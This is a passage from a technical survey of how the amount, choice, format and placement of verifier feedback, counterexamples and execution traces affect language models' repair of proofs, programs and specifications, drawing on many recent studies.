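In the two-phase commit protocol, the first bad state had an abort signal at only one computer. IC3Syn chose a clause from Opus requiring the signal to reach either all computers or none. The whole protocol needed only two requests to Opus, because the clauses it had already proposed also blocked most of the later bad states. IC3Syn solved all 29 protocols with Opus and 27 with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model. Those 27 included four of the six that Opus could not solve without IC3Syn.

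The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing one state at a time. IC3Syn also checks each clause separately and keeps only the good ones, so a single mistake no longer invalidates the whole attempt. If the model finds no acceptable clause, the system can exclude only the known bad states. This guarantees blocking even if the model makes no use of the counterexample, though a clause that excludes only a few states does little to finish the proof.

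Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*, enforce blocking in a system for verifying processor designs with ChatGPT-5.2. To prove a property, the model adds helper assertions, which play the same role as extra invariants. When the proof fails, the system saves the counterexample, a short sequence of states c₀, …, cₖ in which all assertions hold until the last state, where an assertion H fails. After the model's next edit, a solver tests whether the same sequence is still a counterexample:

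all assertions hold in c₀, …, cₖ₋₁, and H fails in cₖ

If the sequence is still a counterexample after the edit, it goes back to the model. An edit can pass this test by strengthening an existing assertion so that one of the earlier states violates it, adding a new assertion with the same effect, or weakening H so that it holds in the last state. A separate search for short runs that violate the new assertions catches many edits that exclude states the processor can reach.

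One of Su and colleagues' examples shows how much the choice of edit matters. A circuit adds three numbers in two different orders. It first stores partial sums in registers r1 to r4, then computes d1 = r1 + r2 and d2 = r3 + r4, and the property is d1 = d2. Suppose r1 is 1 and everything else is 0. The property holds now but fails one step later, when d1 becomes 1 and d2 stays 0. An assertion that excludes only this combination of values is true and blocks the counterexample, but it leaves an enormous number of similar states. The assertion r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 excludes all of them. Their test accepts either assertion, so the system still relies on the model to generalize.

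Su and colleagues tested the system on 76 checks that three conventional configurations had each failed to finish in five hours. It proved 43, one of them only after the time limit. All 33 failures were on one processor that handles numbers bit by bit, where even the shortest counterexamples can take close to 100 steps. They don't report how often the model's first edit failed to block the saved counterexample, although their system must record it.

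### Counterexamples that nobody checks

ExVerus needs several model calls and solver runs to produce its states. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained TopoVerus, a model based on QwQ-32B, to work without these steps. TopoVerus receives a failed Verus proof and the error message, and writes a counterexample, a short rationale and a repaired proof in a single response. The counterexample consists of a state, an execution trace and an explanation of what the state violates.

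The first stage of training used 461 examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had both the failed proof and the correct one in its prompt. Its counterexamples were therefore explanations of a repair it already knew. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward

R = S × [G × (P + λ₁D) + λ₂F]

S is 1 if the model changed only proof annotations and 0 if it changed the code or the specification, so a forbidden edit earns nothing. P is 1 if Verus accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. F rewards responses that contain the required parts, and G reduces the main reward when the reasoning sections are missing. λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

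Some invariants can be proved only with the help of others, and D is higher when a repair states those others first. In a binary search, for example, a claim about the elements to the left of an index is of little use until another invariant keeps the index within the array. Sun and colleagues identified these dependencies by testing which subsets of the invariants in verified proofs are inductive. D is the share of known invariants that appear in the repair, multiplied by the share of dependencies in which the prerequisite comes first.

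The reward does not depend on whether the counterexample is true, so a false one earns full reward if it has the right headings and a correct proof follows it.

TopoVerus solved 61.6% of 471 problems with one chain of up to ten repairs, compared with 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. The effect of the counterexample format is clearest before reinforcement learning, when a version trained to reason in ordinary prose solved 39.3% and one trained with the counterexample format solved 50.5%, or about 53 more problems. Reinforcement learning on P without D raised this to 53.7%, and adding D raised it to the final 61.6%.

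About 33 of the 53 additional problems came from a collection of disguised VerusBench programs, some of which may resemble programs in the training data. On 53 tasks from real systems software, the format reduced the number of successes from eight (15.1%) to five (9.4%). No version was trained to write a similarly structured diagnosis without a concrete state, so the gain might come from the state, the explicit repair plan that accompanies it, or simply a more orderly response.

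Sun and colleagues also tested whether the counterexamples help other models. They took 118 failed proofs, kept the program and the error message fixed, and varied only the diagnosis in the prompt. The table shows how many proofs three other models repaired.

| Source of the diagnosis | DeepSeek-V4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on prose reasoning | 14 | 37 | 16 |
| TopoVerus | 23 | 46 | 18 |

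The largest improvement, nine proofs for DeepSeek-V4, is the 64.3% relative gain in the paper's abstract. The design is close to a proper test of dependence, since only the diagnosis changed. But it compares one diagnosis with another, without a condition that had a placebo or no diagnosis. The prose reasoning may therefore have made repairs worse, and TopoVerus' counterexamples may only have done less damage. Li and Li's results in Lean lend some support to this possibility, since a plain request for a proof often beat a detailed prompt.

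The counterexamples also include explanations alongside the values. In one case, a function returns the cube of every number in an array, and Verus reports a possible overflow. TopoVerus gave the array [10, 20, 30] at index 0. The cube of 10 is 1,000, which doesn't overflow, so this state doesn't violate anything. The explanation that followed was still correct. The precondition limits the size of the cubes, but the loop invariants don't repeat this limit, so Verus can't use it inside the loop. The explanation ended with a recommendation to add the limit to the invariants.

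The array [2000] is a genuine counterexample for this proof because it satisfies the loop invariants at index 0 and its cube is too large for a 32-bit integer. The precondition rules out this array, so the state is unreachable, which shows that an invariant is too weak. TopoVerus reached the right repair without finding this state, and another model given its answer could ignore the numbers in it and follow the recommendation.

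Yang and colleagues report a similar case from a proof about Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of computers. A coding agent with Sonnet 4.5 had left part of the proof empty, and a second attempt with the ordinary prompt also failed. The agent succeeded in another attempt, when it was instructed to write a counterexample first. Its "counterexample" described two successive states and a property that had to hold in the second, but gave no values that violated the property. The agent then listed the missing steps of the proof. The instruction seems to have worked by making the agent describe precisely what it had not yet proved, although with one run of each kind, the success could also be luck.

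False counterexamples don't make the final proofs unsound, because Verus still has to accept those proofs, but they do change what it means to use a counterexample faithfully. Blocking is no longer informative, because a state that never broke the check satisfies σ ⊭ A′ ∧ ¬C′ even if the model changes nothing. Dependence is still meaningful, but a repair may depend only on the explanation and not on the state. The match between diagnosis and edit becomes more relevant, because the model writes both and the counterexample is effectively part of its reasoning.

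The training gives some incentive for such a match, because a diagnosis gets a higher reward when it leads to a better repair. But when the explanation alone is enough for a good repair, the training doesn't reward an accurate state. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent imprecise traces, but they don't report how often it does. ExVerus' one-pass test could estimate this for invariant errors. Changing the values in a counterexample but not its explanation would then show whether the repair depends on the state.

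## How the presentation of feedback changes the repair

ExVerus gives the model states that its baseline doesn't have, but it also selects those states, writes them in the program's own variable names and adds advice. When it repairs more proofs, any of these could be the reason. Three properties of feedback tend to change together like this, and the array-maximum program illustrates each of them:

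- Amount: how much the feedback contains. The prompt might report only that verification failed, name the failed postcondition, or add the values a = [−1, −1], i = 2 and m = 0.
- Choice: which failure it describes. Version A returns the wrong result for both [−1, −1] and [−7, −2]. Starting m at −1 looks like a repair for [−1, −1], but not for [−7, −2], where the maximum is −2.
- Format: how it expresses the same facts, for example as raw solver output, a line of values or a sentence.

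An experiment can isolate one of these only by holding the other two fixed. Few experiments with verifiers do this, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as those involving type errors, regular expressions and text games.

### More detail in type errors

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, varied the amount of detail in type-error messages, which appear when a program has a type conflict, such as using a list where it needs a number. They used Shplait, a small teaching language that works out types itself, so it may detect a conflict far from the mistake that caused it. It reported the faulty line in only 39 of their 60 programs.

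Each of the 60 programs was a broken version of one of ten correct programs and had a single mistake. An agent tried to repair every program ten times with each kind of feedback. The table shows the share of successful repairs, including results from a test in which Krishnamurthi and Flatt replaced all the names in the programs with meaningless ones.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
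|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and location of the conflict | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Types and all expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

The last three rows are a fairly clean test of how the amount of feedback affects repair, since each message contains everything in the one above it. A bug slightly weakens the comparison because some messages meant to contain only the types also included a location. The first row isn't on the same scale because failed tests are a different kind of feedback.

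Qwen's results rise steadily, and the reported trend is highly significant (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸), but that calculation treats ten attempts at the same program as separate evidence. When each program is counted once, listing all the expressions instead of one location improved Qwen's results on 25 programs, worsened them on 17 and made no difference on 18. It is therefore uncertain whether the longest message would also give the best results on a new set of programs.

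The effect on individual programs could be large in either direction. One program used `cons`, which adds an element to a list, where it needed `append`, which joins two lists. Qwen repaired it in all ten attempts when given the types and one location, but in only two when given the full list of expressions. For a queue program, the full list raised successful repairs from zero to ten.

Haiku repaired nearly everything when the names were meaningful, so better messages could not help much. With meaningless names, it did worse when shown the two conflicting types than when shown failed tests, perhaps because tests show what the program should compute. Haiku often recognized the algorithm despite the names, and in one case it identified Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and used that to explain the bug.

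### A counterexample that contains the answer

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, found that the amount of feedback had a much larger effect. Their system, VeriMed, translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. For example, if the dialysis fluid reaches 43 °C during start-up, the machine must disconnect the filter, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm. Sonnet answered by marking each possible action as true or false.

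Let M be the requirements, s the situation and a the answer. Z3 searches for a state that satisfies

M ∧ s ∧ ¬a

If no such state exists, the requirements imply the answer and VeriMed accepts it. Otherwise, Sonnet gets up to five more attempts. Hall and Eiers compared four kinds of feedback after a rejection.

| Feedback | Correct at first, of 65 | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 36 (55.4%) |
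| Notice of rejection | 35 | 38 (58.5%) |
| Violated requirements | 30 | 52 (80.0%) |
| Violated requirements and counterexample | 30 | 64 (98.5%) |

They conclude that the counterexample lets the model locate the fault in its answer. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, that the model can copy the missing action from the counterexample. Every state that Z3 returns satisfies M and s, so it meets the requirements and has every mandatory action switched on. If Sonnet marks the alarm and the disconnection for the 43 °C case but forgets bypass mode, the counterexample must have bypass mode switched on, and Sonnet can correct its answer by copying that value.

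The repair prompt makes copying even easier, because it lists the values that conflict with the previous answer. Each action is either true or false, so a model that knows which value is wrong also knows the right one. The experiment therefore can't distinguish locating the fault from receiving the answer. Questions with numerical answers could distinguish the two. If Sonnet had to give a safe limit, for instance, one state could show that its proposal was wrong without revealing the limit.

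The gain from naming the violated requirements is better evidence that Sonnet uses diagnostic information. The original prompt already includes the text of the relevant requirements, so the feedback adds only the labels of the violated ones. Sonnet still has to reread those requirements and work out which action is missing, yet correct answers rose from 38 to 52. The labels may help little when Sonnet marks an unnecessary action, since this needn't violate any requirement. The counterexample can correct that error too, by showing a permitted state without the action.

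The condition with no feedback is a weak control. Hall and Eiers removed the randomness from Sonnet's answers, so a second attempt at the same prompt would often repeat the first. Resampling without feedback but with normal randomness might have solved more than 36 questions. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the number of correct first attempts varied by five even though the prompts were the same up to that point.

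### Errors and history in termination proofs

Medley and Manolios (2026) found in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* that more feedback does not always help, based on nine ablations with the theorem prover ACL2s. The task was to prove that a function finishes on every input. The model had to supply a measure, a formula whose value is a natural number that gets smaller with each recursive call. Since natural numbers can't decrease forever, the calls must end.

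In one example, the function stops if x is negative and otherwise calls itself with x + y and y − 1 in place of x and y. The measure (y + 1)² + 2x falls by exactly 1 with each call. The absolute value of x would not work as a measure, and the input where x and y are both 0 is a counterexample, because the next call leaves x at 0.

Medley and Manolios gave the models four levels of feedback, each with everything from the level before:

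1. Nothing.
2. The last failed measure.
3. The measure and any errors that prevent ACL2s from reading it, such as unbalanced parentheses.
4. These and the reason why the proof failed, which is a counterexample if ACL2s finds one and the prover's diagnostic otherwise.

Medley and Manolios tested the levels of feedback with and without a history of all earlier attempts, on problems that each combine two functions. Both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B did best with the fourth level and no history, measured by either the number of requests or time. Including the history made the results worse, even though it only added information to the prompt. They also report that the full output a human user sees was less useful than more limited feedback.

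One of the four best set-ups for gpt-oss-120b gave it no feedback. This fits the findings on code and Lean proofs, where fresh attempts often matched or beat repair. The best set-up did use feedback, so telling the model why a proof failed seems to help. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from counterexamples, because the fourth feedback level combines them with ordinary diagnostics.

A transcript from gpt-oss-120b shows that a model can refer to a counterexample repeatedly and still make no progress. After finding that its measure failed for y = 1, the model proposed the same formula with the constant 3121, then 3122, 3123 and so on, noting the failure at y = 1 each time. The constant applied only when y was at most 0, so changing it never affected the measure at y = 1. The model continued until it ran out of space.

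Changing the task helped more than adjusting the feedback. On the harder set, the researchers had ACL2s split each function into simple loops and asked gpt-oss-120b for a measure for each loop. This solved 39% more problems than the model did with the feedback that worked best. The researchers had built the harder set from 42 other problems. Of these, the model solved 70% of those from a university course and 93% of those from termination competitions, while ACL2s' built-in analysis solved 65% and 63%.

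### Grouping counterexamples

A tool can often produce thousands of counterexamples to the same mistake, and which ones a model is shown affects what it can learn. In ExVerus, showing up to ten states instead of one made little difference. Liu and colleagues, working on regular expressions, found a larger effect when they grouped strings that fail for the same reason.

Suppose the correct pattern is the letter S, any digit and then "#run", but the model's expression requires a letter where the digit should be. The ten strings S0#run to S9#run are counterexamples that all expose the same mistake. Liu and colleagues build an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, that accepts exactly the strings on which the two expressions disagree. After the S, all ten digits lead to the same next state, so the system merges them into one symbol and shows the model S[0-9]#run. A proposed expression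 handles this counterexample only if it classifies all ten strings correctly.

Liu and colleagues measured difficulty by how deeply each expression nests the repetition operator. With two levels of nesting, grouping raised the number of successes from 10 to 18 of 21 expressions. With three levels, it raised the number from 11 to 16. They ran each expression only once, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain, but grouping also helped on a second collection with a richer syntax.

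Besides changing which examples the model sees, grouping puts as much information into one counterexample as many separate strings contain, and its notation resembles part of a regular expression. In the richer syntax, a model could copy [0-9] into its answer. But the largest gain was on simple expressions over the letters a, b and c, where the answer can't contain character classes, so copying the notation is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain.

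Results from several of their experiments give a rough idea of what each part adds. For expressions with two levels of nesting, the model found 3 of 21 when given randomly chosen strings, 8 when given individual counterexamples and 15 when given grouped ones. The full system, which also reflects on its errors and retries, found 18. The prompts for individual counterexamples also omitted a preference for short expressions, but this made little difference elsewhere.

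The retries are needed because the models sometimes contradict examples already in the prompt. Removing the consistency check reduced the number of expressions found from 21 to 18 with one level of nesting, from 18 to 14 with two, and from 16 to 14 with three. Removing it made no difference on the harder expressions in the richer syntax.

The check also gives the model extra attempts, which could account for its benefit. A variant that proposed ten expressions at once and kept the best one did no better than the version without reflection or retries, so having more candidates probably doesn't explain the benefit by itself. However, the ten came from a single response and may have been more alike than independent attempts.

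### Prose and keyed records

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tests the format of feedback directly. Its system, VeriHarness, prompts a model to plan up to four commands in a text-based game. If the game rejects a command, the model receives feedback and writes a new plan, up to a limit of four plans per game. The experiment used 50 small games and two older open models.

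| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, of 50 | Llama 3.1 8B, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command, as a keyed record | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and allowed commands, as prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information as a keyed record | 36 | 29 |

Feedback given as a keyed record, here JSON with a label for each piece of information, worked about as well as prose with the same content. The two were also close in a smaller test with random sampling. The 95% intervals for the difference run from −8 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and from −12 to 12 for Llama, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The keyed record needed slightly fewer attempts.

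The list of allowed commands made most of the difference. Ray and Goyal also conclude that the location alone is not enough, but their experiment barely tests this. The original message already gave the number of the rejected command, and the prompt included the rejected plan, so the record with the location and command added almost no new information. It is better seen as another change of format, which again had little effect.

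As in VeriMed, the most useful feedback could contain the answer. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command and listed 12 commands it would accept, including "take spork from type 4 chest". The model copied that wording into its next plan and won. The list gave the model both a useful action and the exact phrase the game required.

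Neither result carries over directly to code. Ray and Goyal tried 15 programming tasks, but Qwen's first program passed the visible test every time, so there was nothing to repair. A verifier also can't usually list the allowed repairs, because the number of possible invariants is unlimited.

Sun and colleagues also tested diagnoses from earlier stages of TopoVerus' training, which provides evidence about format that is closer to verification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 37 of their 118 failed Verus proofs with the prose diagnoses and 38 with diagnoses from a model that had only learned the counterexample format. Reinforcement learning for correct proofs raised the number of repairs to 39, and an additional reward for stating invariants in a useful order raised it to 46.

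For Sonnet, then, the counterexample format made almost no difference until training improved what the model wrote in it. DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, gained as much from the first reinforcement-learning version as from the final one. There is no DeepSeek-V4 result for the format alone, so it could have mattered more there. Because the diagnoses differ in wording and substance as well as format, this is a weaker test than VeriHarness.

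### Where the error appears in the conversation

Format also includes where a message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studies this with failed calls to external tools such as data services. Depending on the error, the right response is to repeat the call, change it, or stop and tell the user. The paper's main comparisons keep the error and the advice the same but move them to different parts of the conversation.

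The presentation of a permanent error strongly affected whether Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped. It stopped in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's output with no advice, but in only 2% when the system deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier request. When the system kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in every case. For a smaller Llama model, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect when it was added to the earlier request.

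Placement had little effect on most other models. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between these two placements was 0.2 percentage points or less. The placements also differ in whether the failed call stays in the conversation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. Deciding whether to call a tool again is also much simpler than repairing a proof. Still, the Llama results show that an apparently minor change in the prompt can make a model ignore correct feedback.

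Accurate advice still mattered more than its placement for completing whole tasks. On a benchmark with deliberately faulty tools, Woo and colleagues' system raised success on visible errors by 10.5 to 14.2 points when it put its advice in a new user message, though its rules found the right advice for only 29.8% of those errors. An alternative that was always given the kind of fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it left its advice in the tool's output, where the models had been less likely to follow it.

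### Counterexamples in Dafny

Dafny would be a good place to test these effects, because its `--counterexamples` option can add concrete values to the ordinary error message for some failed conditions. As with other tools that use Z3, these values may be wrong or describe a state the program never reaches. If the proof only lacks a hint, no real counterexample exists.

Breen and colleagues mention this option in their description of AxDafny, but they don't report a comparison with and without it, so their results don't measure the effect of counterexamples.

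AxDafny was also tested on DafnyBench, a collection of 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions removed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny restored enough of these annotations for 92.7% of the programs to verify, compared with 68.5% for the model in a single attempt. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds.

Counterexamples might have only a small effect on this task because the code is already correct. A counterexample could show that an invariant is too weak, but not that the program is wrong. AxDafny's other benchmark, in which the model writes both code and proof, would be a better test. The experiment would need three versions with the same number of attempts: Dafny's ordinary messages, the same messages with counterexamples, and the same messages with counterexample values from another problem.

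### Format against content

Changing only the format of feedback seems to have little effect on how many tasks a model completes, with exceptions such as the Llama models' sensitivity to placement. Adding information or choosing better examples often has a much larger effect. But the two largest gains from added information, in VeriMed and VeriHarness, came from feedback that could contain the answer. When the model still had to work out the repair, as with type errors, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

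A counterexample from a verifier is usually closer to a type error, in that it shows that something is wrong without showing how to fix it. The state a = [−1, −1], i = 2, m = 0 contains neither the missing invariant nor the correct first value of m. VeriMed's jump to 98.5% is therefore a poor guide to how much counterexamples would help with proof repair.

Format probably matters when it makes the information unreadable, as in the 3,130-line solver log that Yang and colleagues had to decode by hand. Nobody appears to have measured how many more proofs a model repairs when given the same state in readable form.

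## Finding the fault behind a violation

A counterexample can be correct, readable and reachable without revealing the defect. A model checker usually ends its trace at the first state that violates the property, but the rule that caused the violation may have been applied several steps earlier. A language model that edits the rule behind the last step may therefore be changing the wrong one.

### A violation two steps after the mistake

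Suppose two clients, A and B, share a file, and a flag called `free` records whether the file is available. The system has four rules:

- Ask: an idle client starts waiting.
- Take: if `free` is true, a waiting client takes the file and `free` becomes false.
- Give up: a waiting client becomes idle and `free` becomes true.
- Return: a client that has the file becomes idle and `free` becomes true.

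The property is that A and B never have the file at the same time. If both clients start out waiting, a model checker could return this trace:

| Step | Rule | `free` | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | true | waiting | waiting |
| 1 | A takes the file | false | has the file | waiting |
| 2 | B gives up | true | has the file | idle |
| 3 | B asks again | true | has the file | waiting |
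| 4 | B takes the file | false | has the file | has the file |

The property fails at step 4, but the rule for taking the file is correct. The defect is in "Give up", which sets `free` to true at step 2 even though B never had the file.

One repair changes the last step so that a client can take the file only if the other client doesn't have it. The property then holds in every run, so the model checker accepts the change. But `free` is still true while A has the file, so a rule added later that deletes the file whenever `free` is true would delete it while A is using it. Stopping "Give up" from changing the flag would fix the cause.

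After that repair, `free` is true exactly when nobody has the file. If the developers had checked this as a second property from the start, the trace would have ended at the faulty rule in step 2. The distance between the violation and the defect therefore depends on the properties as well as the program.

### What a trace can add

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, describe the same gap in ordinary code. A fault causes a visible failure only if the faulty line runs, corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. A crash usually happens close to where the state was corrupted, and the error message includes a line number there. A failed assertion in a test appears only at the end, and its message gives the same line of the test wherever the fault is.

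They express this difference in bits. Let L be the faulty line, τ the trace of a failing run, y the value it returns and b the verdict, pass or fail. The mutual information I(L; b) is the average amount by which the verdict reduces uncertainty about L. The verdict depends only on the returned value, which is the end of the trace, so

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

Finding one faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes 5 bits, and a verdict supplies at most one.

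However, a model that has the program and the failing input could in principle work out the whole trace itself. Providing the trace mainly saves calculation, which can be considerable. Adnan and Kuhn estimate that a model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

*Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, on this kind of calculation. In one task, it had to predict a program's trace. In an easier one, it received the trace and had to place each entry next to the line of code that produced it. Only exact matches counted as correct.

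| Programs | Trace predicted | Trace matched to the code |
|---|---|---|
| 34 correct student programs | 50% | 88% |
| 38 faulty student programs | 26% | 79% |
| 300 programs from a tutorial site | 15% | 45% |

Most of the mistakes were missing or extra changes to variables, particularly in loops. GPT-4 also sometimes corrected the code when it should have predicted a crash. A real trace would have given GPT-4 a lot of information it couldn't work out itself, but it also had trouble following a trace it was given. Current models are probably much better at both tasks.

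Haque and colleagues got mixed repair results when they added a trace to the failing test in the prompt. GPT-4's repairs rose from 104 to 112 programs in one collection and from 264 to 266 in a second, but fell from 122 to 113 in a third. GPT-3.5 had no clear gain in any of them. In two collections, failed repairs tended to have longer traces, though this may only mean that harder programs run for longer. Traces that another model had shortened gave more consistent results.

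### Traces against fresh samples

Adnan and Kuhn compared traces with blind resampling, using four Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first ran an ordinary repair loop with error messages and kept the tasks that still failed an assertion after five repairs. They then gave each model six new attempts at these tasks, either as independent samples or in a new repair loop with traces. The traces were comments beside the code that showed the values each line had produced. One version traced only the first failing test, and another traced all of them.

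| Collection | Failed tasks, all models | Fresh samples | One trace | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python tasks, models repaired 29.5% of the failed tasks using one trace and solved 22.4% with fresh samples. The abstract gives 26.7% for one trace, which doesn't match the counts. The advantage of using a trace grew from nine tasks with the smallest model to 24 with the largest, mainly because fresh samples solved fewer of the tasks that larger models had failed.

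It is uncertain how much of this lead comes from the traces. The prompts with traces also included the expected and actual results. The original loop provided those results without traces, but Adnan and Kuhn did not rerun it, and a second run would have repaired some tasks by chance.

The clearest change was that the models resubmitted identical code less often. On BigCodeBench, they did this in 28% of attempts in the original loop and in 8% with one trace. The 28% is probably inflated because it comes only from runs in which every attempt failed. But about 70% of the runs with a trace also failed, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The share of attempts that increased the number of passed tests rose only from 13% to 17%.

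On every collection, models repaired more tasks in total when given one trace than when given all of them, though the order was sometimes reversed for individual models. With all traces in the prompt, the models' answers also mentioned the trace less often. Several full traces mostly add length, unlike grouped counterexamples, which condense many failures into one. Even a single trace made each call 15–21% longer. If each call uses ρ times as many tokens, a loop must save at least 1 − 1/ρ of its calls to break even. With one trace, loops saved enough calls on BigCodeBench and HumanEval but not on LiveCodeBench.

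LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems with some hidden tests. When a hidden test fails, the model receives only the fact of the failure, so no trace is possible. The runs with one trace solved 22 tasks, 11 of them on the first attempt, before any feedback. Up to five repairs per task solved the other 11, only as many as the single first attempt.

Traces made little difference even on the public tests, where the models did see them. With one trace, 28.5% of the tasks passed, compared with 27.8% in the original loop. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that competition programs often fail because the model has misunderstood the problem or chosen the wrong algorithm. In that case, a trace only shows the program doing what the model meant it to do. This is plausible, but they did not classify the causes of the failures.

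### Failing assertions in a processor

Das, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, report much larger gains, although their model never saw a trace. They inserted 59 single bugs, such as inverted conditions and changed constants, into six modules of BRISC-V, an open-source processor design. Each module had 24 to 76 assertions that the original design satisfied. They first gave GPT-5.5 the faulty code and told it only that the code contained a bug. If its repair failed the model checker, they told it so in the next prompt and listed the assertions that the faulty code had violated.

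GPT-5.5 repaired 28 bugs from the code alone and 30 of the other 31 after seeing the assertions. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 29, but its detailed results add up to 30.) In the worked example, the buggy code tested for `!hit` instead of `hit`, which is true when the cache holds the requested data. GPT-5.5 first attributed the bug to an unrelated part of the code. It found the inverted test when the prompt included one of the violated assertions, which required the controller to mark the data as invalid in the clock cycle after a certain message with `hit` true.

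The study did not test a plain retry or assertions from a different bug as controls. Still, a plain retry would probably not have repaired 30 of the 31 bugs that the model had just missed. The pattern across bug types also suggests that the assertions' content mattered. GPT-5.5 initially missed all 12 bugs that changed a constant or misplaced an `else` branch, and repaired all 12 with the assertions.

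But the assertions may have helped mainly by supplying the specification. It is often impossible to tell from the code alone which constant the designers intended, and the first prompt contained only the code. The assertion in the worked example also covers a single clock cycle and includes the condition that the bug had inverted, so the violation was very close to the defect. This assertion resembles the extra property about `free`, which would have ended the trace at the faulty rule.

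For the multi-line tests, Das and colleagues put two to eight bugs into the same module. They made 20 such combinations, 18 of them in the smallest module, with 63 bugs in total. GPT-5.5 repaired 34 of the bugs from the code alone and 28 more with the assertions. Most were small, separate bugs in one file, which are easier to repair than a single defect that needs coordinated changes in several places.

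### Traces of plans

A planning domain is a formal description of what each action requires and what it changes. Loading a package onto a truck, for example, requires the package and the truck to be in the same place. If the description omits an effect of one action, a plan may not fail until it reaches a much later action that depends on that effect.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested repairs on 12 domains with randomly added or removed requirements and effects. The models received the faulty domain either alone or with traces of plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular action. One measure was the share of these test plans that gave the correct result after the repair. The other, F1, measured how closely the model's edits matched those that undo the damage, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The table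 gives results for four models with high reasoning effort.

| Model | F1 without traces | F1 with traces | Plans right without traces | Plans right with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 82% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.69 | 0.82 | 65% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.71 | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.40 | 0.11 | 58% | 11% |

Traces lowered the best F1 from 0.87 to 0.82, and from 0.85 to 0.78 at the default effort. Without traces, models could often guess what had changed from the names of the actions alone. With traces, the three 2026 models in the table got more of the test plans right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched the original errors much better. Qwen3-32B, from 2025, did far worse. Some of the prompts with traces exceeded the models' length limits or led to unusable answers, so the losses may be due more to length than to reasoning. Each model had only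 one run per domain.

A conventional repair algorithm got every test plan right, as it is designed to, but its F1 was only 0.49. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of edits that satisfies all the traces and ignores what the names mean. A repair can therefore satisfy every trace and still miss most of the original errors.

### Turning a report into instructions

Some systems interpret the checker's output before the repairing model sees it. Alhanahnah, Hasan and colleagues tested this in *An empirical evaluation of pre-trained large language models* (2025), using Alloy, a specification language whose analyzer searches for counterexamples up to a size limit. They gave OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 up to six attempts at each of 38 faulty specifications. After a failed attempt, the model received a bare rejection, the analyzer's report, or at most two sentences of advice on what to change.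 A second copy of the model wrote the advice after reading the report and the failed specification.

| Model | Bare rejection | Analyzer's report | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4-32k | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17 | 19 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 27 | 28 |

The report added only one to three repairs for each model. Advice usually added many more, though for GPT-4o, the strongest model, it was hardly better than the report. One specification allowed teaching assistants to grade their own assignments. No model repaired it when given a bare rejection or the report, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did when given advice. Alhanahnah and colleagues did not test advice written without the report, so the gain may come from a second look at the specification rather than a better reading of the counterexample.

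Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Event-B Agent*, use fixed rules for part of this interpretation. Their system builds models in Event-B, a language that describes a system as a set of events, each with actions and with guards, the conditions under which it can occur. GPT-5 writes the model from a list of requirements, and the system then checks it in two stages:

1. A model checker looks for violations within chosen bounds. If it finds one, GPT-5 receives the trace and corrects the model.
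2. Provers try to prove the required properties for all states. If a proof fails, the system compares the unfinished proof with seven known patterns and gives GPT-5 the matching repair rules. GPT-5 chooses from a fixed set of edits, such as strengthening a guard, and fills in the details.

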